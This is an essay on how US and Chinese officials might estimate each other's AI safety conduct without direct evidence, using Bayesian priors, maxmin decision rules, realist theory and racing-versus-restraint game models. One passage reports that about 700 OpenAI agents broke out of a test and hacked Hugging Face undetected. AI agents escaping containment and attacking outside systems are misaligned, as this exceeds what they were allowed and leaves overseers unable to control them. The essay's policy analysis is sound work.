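# What to assume about a rival state's AI safety conduct when direct evidence is missing

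## What is unknown about a rival's AI safety, and why

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems. These systems write software, find security holes in other people's software and increasingly help to build their successors. They can also do serious harm if people misuse them or their developers lose control of them, and some of that harm would cross borders. Each government therefore has reason to care whether the other country's developers test dangerous systems, limit what the systems can do, secure them against theft and delay them when something looks wrong. A country's *safety conduct* consists of these actions and does not include speeches or plans.

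Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a good view of the other side's conduct. An official in Washington who must advise the president on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, in December 2026 has three options. She can recommend *restraint*, which means slowing, pausing or limiting development to reduce risk, though this would weaken the American competitive position somewhat. She can recommend *racing*, which means speeding up and accepting less safety because China might build more advanced systems first. Or she can recommend negotiating before doing either. Her advice depends partly on what happens inside Chinese companies, and she has no reliable report on that, so she has to make an assumption. An official in Beijing has to do the same about American companies.

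### Capability, intentions and safety conduct

Public debate about a rival often confuses three unknowns. *Capability* is what the rival's systems can do. *Intentions* are what its leaders want and plan. *Safety conduct* is what the state and its developers do about the dangers of AI. Evidence about one is usually weak evidence about the others.

Capability is the easiest thing to estimate about a rival's AI, because outsiders can test any model they can get hold of. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. The writer thinks the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models. Both figures are open to dispute, and neither is evidence of whether a Chinese company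 would shelve a model that failed a safety test.

Intentions are harder to know, and officials mostly infer them. The Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* reports that American officials have evidence that Chinese-linked entities try to steal or replicate the best American models, which suggests that China wants similar capabilities. China's spy chief has warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and a US official in the same article took this as a fair picture of private thinking in Beijing. Both inferences may be right, because a government can want the most powerful systems and also fear losing control of them. But an outsider who was certain of both would still not know how carefully anyone in China tests AI systems.

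A leading AI developer can still be careful about safety. In late November 2026 Anthropic, one of the two leading American companies, postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had caused the delay and the company wanted stronger safeguards first (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). The pause is partial, since smaller research runs continue, but delaying the flagship model is still a real sacrifice.

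A developer can also be behind and careless. ChinaTalk's writer points to evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush out their models. Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) cites an analysis that found only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 had a published safety report. The context suggests these were Chinese models, though she does not say so outright.

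A company can also lead the race and be careless, or trail and be careful. In July, about 700 AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) from OpenAI, one of the leaders, broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Tencent, which is behind, recently released an 81-page safety document that included independent evaluations. So it is a mistake to infer how careful a country is from its place in the race. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum in September that "you cannot do safety from second place". Tencent does not fit that claim as a description of how trailing companies behave, though she may be right that a trailing country cannot set the terms for everyone else.

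### Why direct evidence is scarce

The security measures that protect developers' work from competitors and thieves also keep outsiders from checking their safety practices. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. That is good safety conduct, and it also makes Anthropic harder for Beijing to observe. Chinese companies more often publish their weights, which lets foreigners test the finished product. But published weights don't include a record of what the company tested before release or what it decided to ignore.

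Outsiders also know little about models that companies have not released. Epoch dates models by public release, and a ChinaTalk article argues that this hides part of the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months. The article adds two months to the estimate to account for this. The delay is a bigger problem for safety, because a company can run a dangerous model internally for its own research long before any outsider can examine it. Thorbecke writes that employees at both American companies reportedly worry about such unreleased models. She also notes that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed, so Americans face some of the same difficulty with Chinese firms.

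Sometimes the developer does not know about a safety failure either. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI did not learn that its agents had escaped until the victim told it. A foreign spy reading the safety team's mail before then would have found nothing about the escape. Even excellent intelligence is therefore limited, because spies cannot steal reports on incidents the developer has not discovered.

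A rival's conduct is also hard to predict because companies train the models, and governments control those companies to different degrees. In September, while Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, President Trump called the growing concern about AI dangers a "hoax". An observer in Beijing has to decide which of the two better predicts American conduct, and the answer may differ from one company to the next. In China, the state has more control over product releases. Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that most new public-facing models must be registered and undergo a series of government tests, but the rules generally target political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders or chatbots that create dependency. An American official who knew these rules would still have to guess what a Chinese company does with a model it keeps in-house.

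Finally, intentions change, sometimes within months. The Trump administration began 2026 hostile to oversight, but over the summer parts of it came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. In September the president rejected calls to slow down. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive, and that the two leaders had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). A Chinese analyst who estimated American intentions in the spring would have had to revise that estimate several times.

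### How partial evidence changes an estimate

Scarce evidence still counts for something, and probability theory gives a rule for how much. Suppose the official in Washington wants to know how likely it is that a leading Chinese developer holds back its best models until they pass serious tests for dangerous abilities. Her *prior* is the probability that she gives this claim before she considers the evidence in question. She might take it from a *base rate*: how often something similar has happened in a set of comparable past cases, known as the *reference class*. If she collected 20 past rivalries over dangerous technology and found that the rival accepted real costs for safety in 5 of them, the base rate would be 25%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

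The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 25% means one chance for the claim against three chances against it, or odds of 1 to 3. Now the developer publishes a long safety report with outside evaluations. The official judges that a careful developer would publish such a report with a probability of 60%, and a careless one, wanting the good publicity, with a probability of 20%. Dividing the first number by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which says how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 3. The rule is:

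new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/3 × 3 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%. The report has doubled her estimate, but she is still far from certain because careless developers publish reports too.

A missing report also has a likelihood ratio, which people often misjudge. On the same numbers, a careful developer has a 40% chance of publishing no report, and a careless one has an 80% chance. The ratio is one half, so a missing report would lower her estimate from 25% to about 14%. But if only 5% of careful developers and 1% of careless ones publish, a missing report lowers her estimate only from 25% to about 24%. Where publication is as rare as the 3.6% figure that Thorbecke cites, a missing report is weak evidence about any single company.

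A statement that careful and reckless governments are equally likely to make has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the official's estimate. The official may multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only when those pieces are independent of one another, given the claim. For example, five speeches that repeat one party line are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

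### Two games

How much the official's estimate of Chinese restraint matters depends on the situation the two states are in, which game theory describes in two standard ways. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, describes this kind of problem at two levels. A company that delays a product or spends heavily on safety may fall behind other companies, and a country that imposes limits may fall behind other countries. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, the official would not need the estimate, because racing would be better for her state even if she were 95% sure of Chinese restraint. To make restraint the better choice, the two states would have to change the payoffs, for instance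 by attaching penalties to racing.

In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either of them alone can catch only a hare. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing. Applied to AI, each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. Two governments that would both rather hold back can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In this game, a state's estimate of how likely its rival is to show restraint can decide whether it holds back itself. The lowest probability at which restraint is the better choice is the *trust threshold*, which depends on the payoffs.

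The official does not know which game she is in, because that depends on what the rival wants. Game theorists call such a hidden characteristic a player's *type*. One type of government might stop racing under the right conditions, while another never would. The two sides may also disagree about what is at stake. American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and some of their leaders expect it to take off soon. Their Chinese counterparts also work on it but, according to Chan, think takeoff is a long way off and so see little reason to slow down for it. A government that does not expect a catastrophe gains little from cooperating to avoid one. Its payoffs are then closer to those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the other side believes both are in a stag hunt.

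### Mutual distrust in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI, but little had come of the agreement by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In an essay published shortly before then, Amodei called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to keep China from getting the most advanced chips. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering", while senior American officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Analysts interviewed for CBS News's *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* treated the distrust itself as a danger.

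The late-September summit produced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting later that month brought promises of more cooperation, days after Washington had again tightened its technology restrictions. The two governments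 now have the outline of a way to exchange evidence, but there is little sign that they have exchanged any.

Without direct evidence, people fall back on defaults, and three recur in the public debate. One is to assume that the rival is racing. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, summed up this view on television: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Another is to assume that the rival resembles oneself. Chan finds this habit among AI safety experts who take for granted that Beijing shares their worries. The third is to assume nothing firm and look for policies that work either way. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that the United States has a security interest in AI safety whether or not it trusts China.

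The official in Beijing has the same three defaults to choose from. She can read Amodei's essay, but he could have written much the same text out of a sincere fear of AI or a wish to hold China back, so it should change her view only a little. She can see one American company delay a training run while the president insists that whoever wins AI wins. The American models that matter most to her may be ones that no outsider has used. Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, made much the same complaint about the United States as Sacks did about China. It wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules bind its own companies.

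## Ways to choose a starting probability

An official weighing restraint against racing needs a probability, but the three defaults in the public debate are attitudes. Each corresponds to a more exact rule that mathematicians, economists or intelligence analysts use when they know little. The choice of rule matters because most evidence about a rival's AI is weak, and weak evidence changes the starting estimate only slightly.

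To compare the rules, it helps to hold one claim fixed. Let it be that China's leading developers will hold back over the next year. The official in Washington wants a prior for this claim. (The case counts and payoffs in her calculations are invented.)

### Indifference and Laplace's rule

The simplest rule is the principle of indifference. An analyst lists the possibilities and, if she has no reason to favour any of them, gives each the same probability. If she lists two, that China races or that it holds back, holding back gets 1/2. But she could just as well add a third, that China hedges, for example by testing its public products carefully while speeding up in-house research. Holding back then gets 1/3, although she has learned nothing new about China.

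The probability changes even more if she counts companies. Suppose four Chinese developers matter and the claim requires all of them to hold back. If she gives each one even odds of holding back and treats them as independent, the probability that all four do is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. An adviser who wants a low number can always get one by dividing racing into more kinds. For her decision, the official mainly needs to separate conduct that would make American restraint worthwhile from conduct that would not. This leaves her with two possibilities again, but it gives her no reason to think they are equally likely.

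Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found a rule for cases where a short record exists. If something has happened k times on n occasions, the probability that it happens on the next one is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose Chinese developers have faced four clear choices between safety and speed, and have chosen safety once. The observed frequency is 25%, while Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/6, or 33%, chance that they will choose safety next time. If they had never chosen safety, the rule would give 1/6 instead of zero, which is sensible after only four occasions. With no record at all, it gives 1/2, the same as treating both choices as equally likely.

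That agreement follows from how Laplace derived the rule. He assumed an unknown underlying frequency f and treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any record exists. He then weighted each value by how well it fits the record, in proportion to f^k × (1 − f)^(n − k). The weighted average of f is (k + 1)/(n + 2). In effect, the rule adds two imaginary occasions to the record, one of each kind. With three possible outcomes it adds three, and the formula becomes (k + 1)/(n + 3), which here gives 2/7, or 29%. So the official's list of possibilities still affects the answer, but less as the record grows. If rivals held back in 5 of 20 past cases, the two versions give 27% and 26%.

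A bigger weakness is that the rule treats all the occasions as alike. Sebastian Rosato raises this problem for military intentions in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He allows that a state's past actions may be informative if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same conditions at home and abroad, but argues that those conditions keep changing. Conditions have changed quickly in AI too, so a company's choice about a chatbot in 2023 may be weak evidence of what it would do with a system that can hack other companies.

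The record may also be incomplete. The official in Beijing knows that Anthropic postponed its main training run in November. With one act of restraint on one known occasion, the rule gives her a probability of 2/3 that the company will show restraint next time. But she knows about this occasion because the company announced it, and a company that notices a danger and carries on has no reason to announce that. If she assumes that the company also carried on despite a danger on three unannounced occasions, the rule gives her 1/3.

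### Reasoning from oneself or from the rival's incentives

An official can inspect only her own country from the inside, so she may ask what it has done in the rival's position. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to this single case, puts the probability of the rival's restraint at 2/3 if her country held back and 1/3 if it raced. One case can't justify more confidence than that, even when the two countries are alike.

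A rival state is often unlike one's own. Intelligence analysts use the term *mirror-imaging* for the error of filling gaps in knowledge about a foreign government by assuming that it thinks like one's own. The American AI safety experts whom Kyle Chan criticises make this error, which could lead them to expect restraint from Chinese developers who see no urgent reason for it. The error can also make a rival look worse than it is. An official whose own government would cheat on an agreement may conclude that the other side is certain to.

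A subtler version is to assume that the rival knows what one knows about oneself. The second part of *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interview with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, gives a Cold War example. The interviewers, Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams, recall that the Soviets knew they were not planning to attack. Mikhail Gorbachev had to work out that the West might still have good reason to fear Soviet forces. Similarly, an American official who has met Anthropic's safety staff may forget that officials in Beijing have not met them.

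Reasoning from the rival's incentives avoids some of this, because it starts from the rival's beliefs and interests. The official asks what Chinese leaders would gain from each course if they saw the world in a certain way, and then weighs the different ways they might see it. Say she thinks there is a 30% chance that they regard a loss of control over AI as a near-term danger. If they do, she expects restraint with a probability of 60%, and if they don't, 10%. Her prior is then:

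0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

If she raises the 30% to 60%, the result becomes 40%. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows where she and a colleague disagree. They may agree on what a worried Chinese government would do and differ only about whether it is worried.

Rosato has two objections to inferences of this kind. First, a rival's goals are hard to establish. Historians with access to the archives still argue about whether imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. Second, knowing a state's goal doesn't reveal how it will pursue it, since a state that wants only security may act peacefully or try to eliminate its rivals. In an exchange of letters about China's aims in the journal *International Security* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026), one contributor similarly argues that Beijing's tolerance for risk has grown with its capabilities, even if its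 goals have stayed the same. The Chinese Communist Party's fear of runaway AI could likewise lead to strict testing or to a rush to master the technology before the Americans do.

The method is also somewhat circular, because China's incentives depend partly on what Beijing expects Washington to do, and therefore on the Chinese official's prior about the United States.

### Ranges and worst cases

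These rules have produced starting probabilities between 25% and 67%, excluding the stricter claim about four companies and the imagined record with no restraint. The official could pick one, or keep the whole range and admit she has no good reason to prefer any point in it. If she kept the range, she would update both ends by the usual rule as new evidence arrived. A safety report with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the lower end from 25% to 50% and the upper end from 67% to 86%.

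A range of starting probabilities is more honest than a single number, but the analyst still has to choose its endpoints. A range from 0 to 100% is useless, even though it looks like the safest choice, because no evidence can change either end. A probability of 0 means odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. A probability of 100% has the same problem, since the odds against the claim are then 0.

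Two analysts might give Chinese restraint different priors, one 1% and the other 0. Both then see three independent pieces of evidence for restraint, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. The first analyst multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 99 by 125 and reaches 56%. The second stays at 0, and would stay there after a hundred inspections, because she in effect decided beforehand that nothing China did could count in its favour. Few analysts would write down a 0, but someone with a fixed image of an enemy may reason much as if she had.

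A range also doesn't tell the official what to do when some of its numbers favour restraint and others favour racing. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put the cautious answer into mathematical form in 1989, under the name *maxmin expected utility*. For each option, she calculates the expected payoff at every probability in her range and keeps only the lowest result. She then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, with C for the set of probabilities she considers possible and u for the payoff, she picks the act a that maximises:

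min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

Suppose she has three options: full restraint, insured restraint and racing. Under full restraint, the United States stops its most dangerous work and makes no preparations in case it is wrong about China. Under insured restraint, it stops the same work but keeps the chips, the staff and a rehearsed plan for resuming within weeks.

| Option | Payoff if China holds back | Payoff if China races | Lowest expected payoff, range 25–67% | Lowest expected payoff, range 0–100% |
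|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restraint | 10 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| Insured restraint | 8 | −2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Racing | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the narrower range, maxmin favours insured restraint. With the widest range it favours racing, because every option now has its lowest result if China is certain to race. The payoffs and the degree of caution are the same in both columns, so the range alone changed the advice. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions, including a dislike of unknown odds, will choose as if she had a set of probabilities in mind and judged each option by its lowest expected result across that set, but they did not claim to know which range is right.

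The worst case also depends on the option, so assuming the worst doesn't always mean assuming that China is racing. That is the worst case for full restraint, but if the official is considering sabotaging a Chinese data centre, the worst case may be that China had been holding back and stops doing so after the attack.

The safety of American systems is also unknown. The −1 for racing against a racing China makes little allowance for a disaster that American haste might cause. If the official assumed the worst about American systems as well, she would have to enter much lower numbers in both cells of the racing row, and even the widest range would no longer favour racing. Someone who assumes the worst about the rival but an average outcome from the technology should have to defend that choice.

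### The realist argument for assuming the worst

The most developed defence of worst-case assumptions comes from realism, a school of international relations that explains states' behaviour mainly by their competition for power and security. Realists start from *anarchy*, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer argue that great powers do best to gain as much power as they can.

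In the first part of *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), John Mearsheimer lists five assumptions: the system is anarchic, all great powers have some ability to attack one another, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want to survive, and they act rationally. He stresses that he does not assume hostility, and says every great power might be content with the world as it is. But he argues that leaders still have "little choice but to assume worst case" because nobody will rescue them if they wrongly trust a rival.

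Mearsheimer considers an objection from rational choice scholars, who think a state can prove its good intentions with a *costly signal*, an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. He doubts this because the usual proposal is to build only defensive weapons, which he thinks are almost impossible to tell from offensive ones. In the last decade of the Cold War, some European experts wanted NATO to adopt forces with so little mobility that they could hardly attack anyone. He replies that such forces could not have stopped a Soviet offensive either. AI poses a similar difficulty because the isolated clusters that protect Anthropic's models from thieves would also be a good place to hide a reckless project.

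Mearsheimer's best argument applies even if a government is peaceful and can prove it, because the proof covers only its present intentions. Ten years later, its leaders may have changed their minds or been replaced. If so, a rival that relaxed in the meantime has given up power it now needs.

*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) concludes that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. Rosato's 2015 brief explains some of the reasons. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. States that plan aggression have a motive to look peaceful, and peaceful states may want to look dangerous to deter others. Joining an international institution proves little, because powerful states can break its rules.

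In probability terms, Rosato argues that most evidence about intentions has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He may well be right about much of it, but then an official who began at 25% stays at about 25% and has no reason to drop to 0. To get from "we cannot know" to "we must act as if they were hostile", realists also need to claim that misplaced trust does far more harm than misplaced suspicion. Mearsheimer makes that claim, and most of the dispute depends on it.

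### The replies

Stephen Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, asks whether states respond to the mere possibility of conflict or to its probability. He identifies three reasons that Mearsheimer and like-minded realists give for focusing on possibility. War can destroy a state, a state can never be certain of others' intentions, which may change, and its own defences are its only real assurance. Brooks accepts that all three may be true but denies that they compel a rational state to reason from the worst case. Military preparation is expensive, so when an attack is unlikely, a rational government might accept slightly more danger in exchange for a stronger economy. He argues that realists who rule this out have added the psychological assumption that states are unusually fearful.

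Brooks also points out that Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s both put economic capacity ahead of the highest level of military protection. These examples show that states do not always act on the worst case, though Britain's experience is a poor argument for doing otherwise. Brooks leaves open whether the worst-case assumption describes most states well.

In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, depending on how one reads them. He also argues that offensive realism implicitly treats national survival as an absolute goal. If it were one, any reduction in danger, however small, would justify any sacrifice. Real governments don't behave like that, and an official who did would have to both race and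 stop racing, since either course carries some risk to survival.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from defensive realists, who also start from anarchy and self-help but deny that these always favour competition. Charles Glaser's *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help* (1994–95) sets out the argument. In his account, uncertainty about a rival's motives makes both restraint and competition risky. A greedy rival might exploit restraint, but a rival that is arming only out of fear will become more afraid and more dangerous if it faces an arms build-up. A state can also lose the arms race that it starts. The government therefore has to compare the risks of restraint and competition, and it overlooks the risks of competition if it assumes the worst about the rival.

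Mearsheimer has objected that Glaser's later theory is normative, meaning that it sets out how states should act rather than explaining how they do act. This is a fair complaint if the aim is to explain the history of great powers. It has less force for an official deciding what to assume, because her question is also normative.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied directly to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*. In his wider work on reassurance, Kydd argues that a state which wants only security can safely make gestures that an aggressor cannot. If so, some evidence about motives has a likelihood ratio well above 1, which is enough for the defensive realists' case because it never required certainty.

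Booth, Wheeler and Williams pressed Mearsheimer on the same point in the second part of the interview. They said that assuming the worst can create the hostility it was meant to guard against and that assuming the best invites exploitation, so states should move carefully between the two. Their example was Gorbachev, who cut forces suited to surprise attack until the West found it hard to keep believing it was a trick. Mearsheimer answered that the Soviet Union was collapsing, and that its weakness reassured the West more than any signal did. He also complained that his interviewers never explained exactly how a state can convey its future intentions, and they had no real answer.

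On balance, the realists are right about the distant future, but their argument weakens as the period gets shorter. Nobody in Washington can know who will govern China in ten years or what they will want. But a government considering a six-week pause only has to guess about the next six weeks, and it can end the pause if the guess is wrong. This would not hold for a technology in which a few weeks' lead became permanent. Some American AI executives fear that AI is such a technology, and for anyone who agrees with them, the realist argument is almost as strong for a short pause.

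The argument also applies less well to safety than to war. Mearsheimer and Rosato write about whether states will use force, from which a selfish rival may gain a lot. But careful testing of AI is partly in the rival's own interest, because a system that escapes its developers' control may do its first damage at home. A Chinese government that cared nothing for Americans could still want its companies to be careful. Distrust of China's intentions is therefore a poor basis for a very low estimate of its safety conduct.

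### Believing the worst and insuring against it

A homeowner buys fire insurance even though she thinks a fire is unlikely, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. If the premium rose to half the value of the house, she would probably stop paying, although a fire would be no less likely.

Mearsheimer reasons in much the same way when he gives practical advice, guarding against the worst case only when the burden is reasonable. His interviewers suggested that, by his own logic, the United States should have attacked Iraq, since nobody could be sure what a nuclear-armed Iraq might do in 10 or 15 years. He agreed that the future was uncertain and said he would have liked to see every other country's nuclear weapons disappear, but he had opposed the war because a cost-benefit analysis favoured containment. When they asked whether 30,000 American troops would be a small commitment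 for keeping Europe peaceful, he said no.

Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, surveys great-power competition since 1800 and looks ahead fifty years. According to a summary in India's World, he considers at least one major crisis between the United States and China in that time "likely, maybe even highly likely". That forecast is gloomy but not certain, and a leader could plan differently for a 60% chance of a crisis than for a 95% chance.

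For the official, insured restraint scores 2 points lower than full restraint if China holds back and 8 points higher if China races. It is therefore better than full restraint when the probability of Chinese restraint is below 80%, and it is better than racing when that probability is above about 17%. Her whole range, from 25% to 67%, lies between these limits, so she can choose insured restraint without settling on a single number. If she believed the worst and put the probability at 0, she would race.

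Caution can distort advice when it is applied to the estimate as well as the decision. Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of Chinese restraint is 40%, but reports 25% to be on the safe side. Her superior, also wanting to be safe, passes on 15%. The official takes this for an honest estimate and recommends racing because it is below the 17% threshold for racing, though neither the analyst nor her superior believed the probability was that low.

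## Game models: how much trust restraint requires

The 17% and 80% limits in the official's last calculation came from invented payoffs. A game model derives payoffs from more basic beliefs, such as how dangerous the technology is and how much it matters who gets it first. The official can then see which beliefs raise or lower her trust threshold.

### A game with one move

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. If a state builds one first and can control it, that state receives W and the other receives L, which is normally negative. A superintelligence, once built, escapes control with probability p, in which case both states receive D, a much larger loss.

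If both states hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it expects (1 − p)W + pD and the other expects (1 − p)L + pD. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD.

When the rival races, racing is the better reply. Holding back would not lower the danger, since the rival builds the system anyway, and it would give up the even chance of winning. The kind of game therefore depends on what a state prefers when its rival holds back. Racing alone pays (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the catastrophic loss, and mutual restraint pays 0. The two are equal when:

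p = W / (W + |D|)

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the danger p is below this threshold and a Stag Hunt if it is above. The threshold is 50% when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% when it is nine times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad.

L does not appear in the formula, so an official's dread of a Chinese victory cannot turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. It does give her a strong reason to race if China races, and it raises the amount of trust she needs to hold back.

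### The trust threshold

Let q be the probability that the official gives to Chinese restraint. If China holds back, American restraint avoids a bad gamble and is better than racing by p|D| − (1 − p)W. If China races, American restraint is worse than racing by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, the value of the lost chance to win. Restraint is the better choice when:

q × [p|D| − (1 − p)W] ≥ (1 − q) × (1 − p)(W − L)/2

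If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, so that L = −W, this simplifies to:

q ≥ (1 − p)W / (p|D|)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. It is calculated from the payoffs above, so it is only as reliable as they are. The table sets W at 1, L at −1 and D at −9.

| Danger (p) | Both hold back | Race while rival holds back | Hold back while rival races | Both race | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
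| 10% | 0 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −0.9 | 100% |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 44% |
| 30% | 0 | −2.0 | −3.4 | −2.7 | 26% |

In the middle row, a state that races alone has an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 9, for an expected payoff of −1.0. A state that holds back alone has an 80% chance of losing 1 and a 20% chance of losing 9, for an expected payoff of −2.6. If the official puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 44%, racing and holding back both have an expected payoff of about −1.4. At a danger of 10%, she would have to be certain of Chinese restraint for holding back to match racing, because racing alone has an expected payoff of 0 at this crossover point.

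The official estimated the chance of Chinese restraint at 25% to 67%. With these payoffs, that whole range is below the threshold if she thinks the danger is under about 14%, and above it if she thinks the danger is over about 31%. Where the true chance lies within her range matters only if she puts the danger between those two figures. Two advisers who agree that China has a 50% chance of holding back will still give opposite advice if one puts the danger at 15%, where the threshold is 63%, and the other puts it at 20%, where the threshold is below 50%. Some disputes that appear to be about whether China can be trusted are therefore probably about how dangerous AI is.

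The threshold also depends on how bad losing is. At a danger of 20%, it falls from 44% to 29% if losing does no harm (L = 0) and rises to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good (L = −3).

Chinese leaders make the same calculation with their own numbers. If they put the danger at 5%, no amount of American reassurance would make restraint their better choice. Unless they have some other reason to go slowly, the official should therefore put the probability of Chinese restraint no higher than the probability that they see enough danger to want it.

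This game assumes that only the winner's system counts, so a second racer adds no danger. That assumption may make restraint look worse than it is. If both states finished their systems, and each system had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the danger from mutual racing would be 36%. The payoff from mutual racing would then be about −3.2, compared with −2.6 for holding back alone. Restraint would be better whatever China did, so the official would not need to trust China.

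### When somebody is sure to build it

The game also assumes that two restrained states can keep superintelligence from being built. The basic model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, assumes instead that exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that builds AGI receives a larger benefit, but the other still gains something from using the technology.

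Their main result resembles the crossover above. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are larger, both countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Restraint is worth less in such a world, because it only makes the eventual system safer. Suppose, in the one-move game, that an accelerated system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 5% chance, and a country that accelerates alone is sure to win. If both are careful, each now expects −0.45 instead of 0, and the trust threshold rises from 44% to 59%. If careful work only reduces the danger to 15%, mutual care yields −1.35 while accelerating alone yields −1.0, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The official therefore needs to judge how much the extra time would improve safety, since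 a pause adds very little if nobody learns how to control the technology during it.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it rules out the case in which Washington is worried and Beijing is not. It also means neither country is in doubt about what the other wants. Their model is a good guide to how incentives could trap two similar governments, but the official cannot use it to judge how much doubt about China she can accept.

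### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the bleakest conclusion: a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. He compares two positions at the moment when AGI is ready for use. The leader deploys it and the follower does not. In the notation used above, with V for the value of the technology, I for the cost of the investment and almost nothing left for the follower, the payoffs are:

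leader: (1 − p)V − p|D| − I

follower: −p|D|

Both lines contain the same catastrophe term, so it drops out when a state compares them. The state prefers to lead whenever (1 − p)V is greater than I, however large D is. With V = 1, I = 0.1, a danger of 20% and a catastrophe of −9, leading yields −1.1 and following yields −1.8. A rational state would deploy, although it would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the set of such cases the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected payoff from deployment falls while the incentive to be first stays the same.

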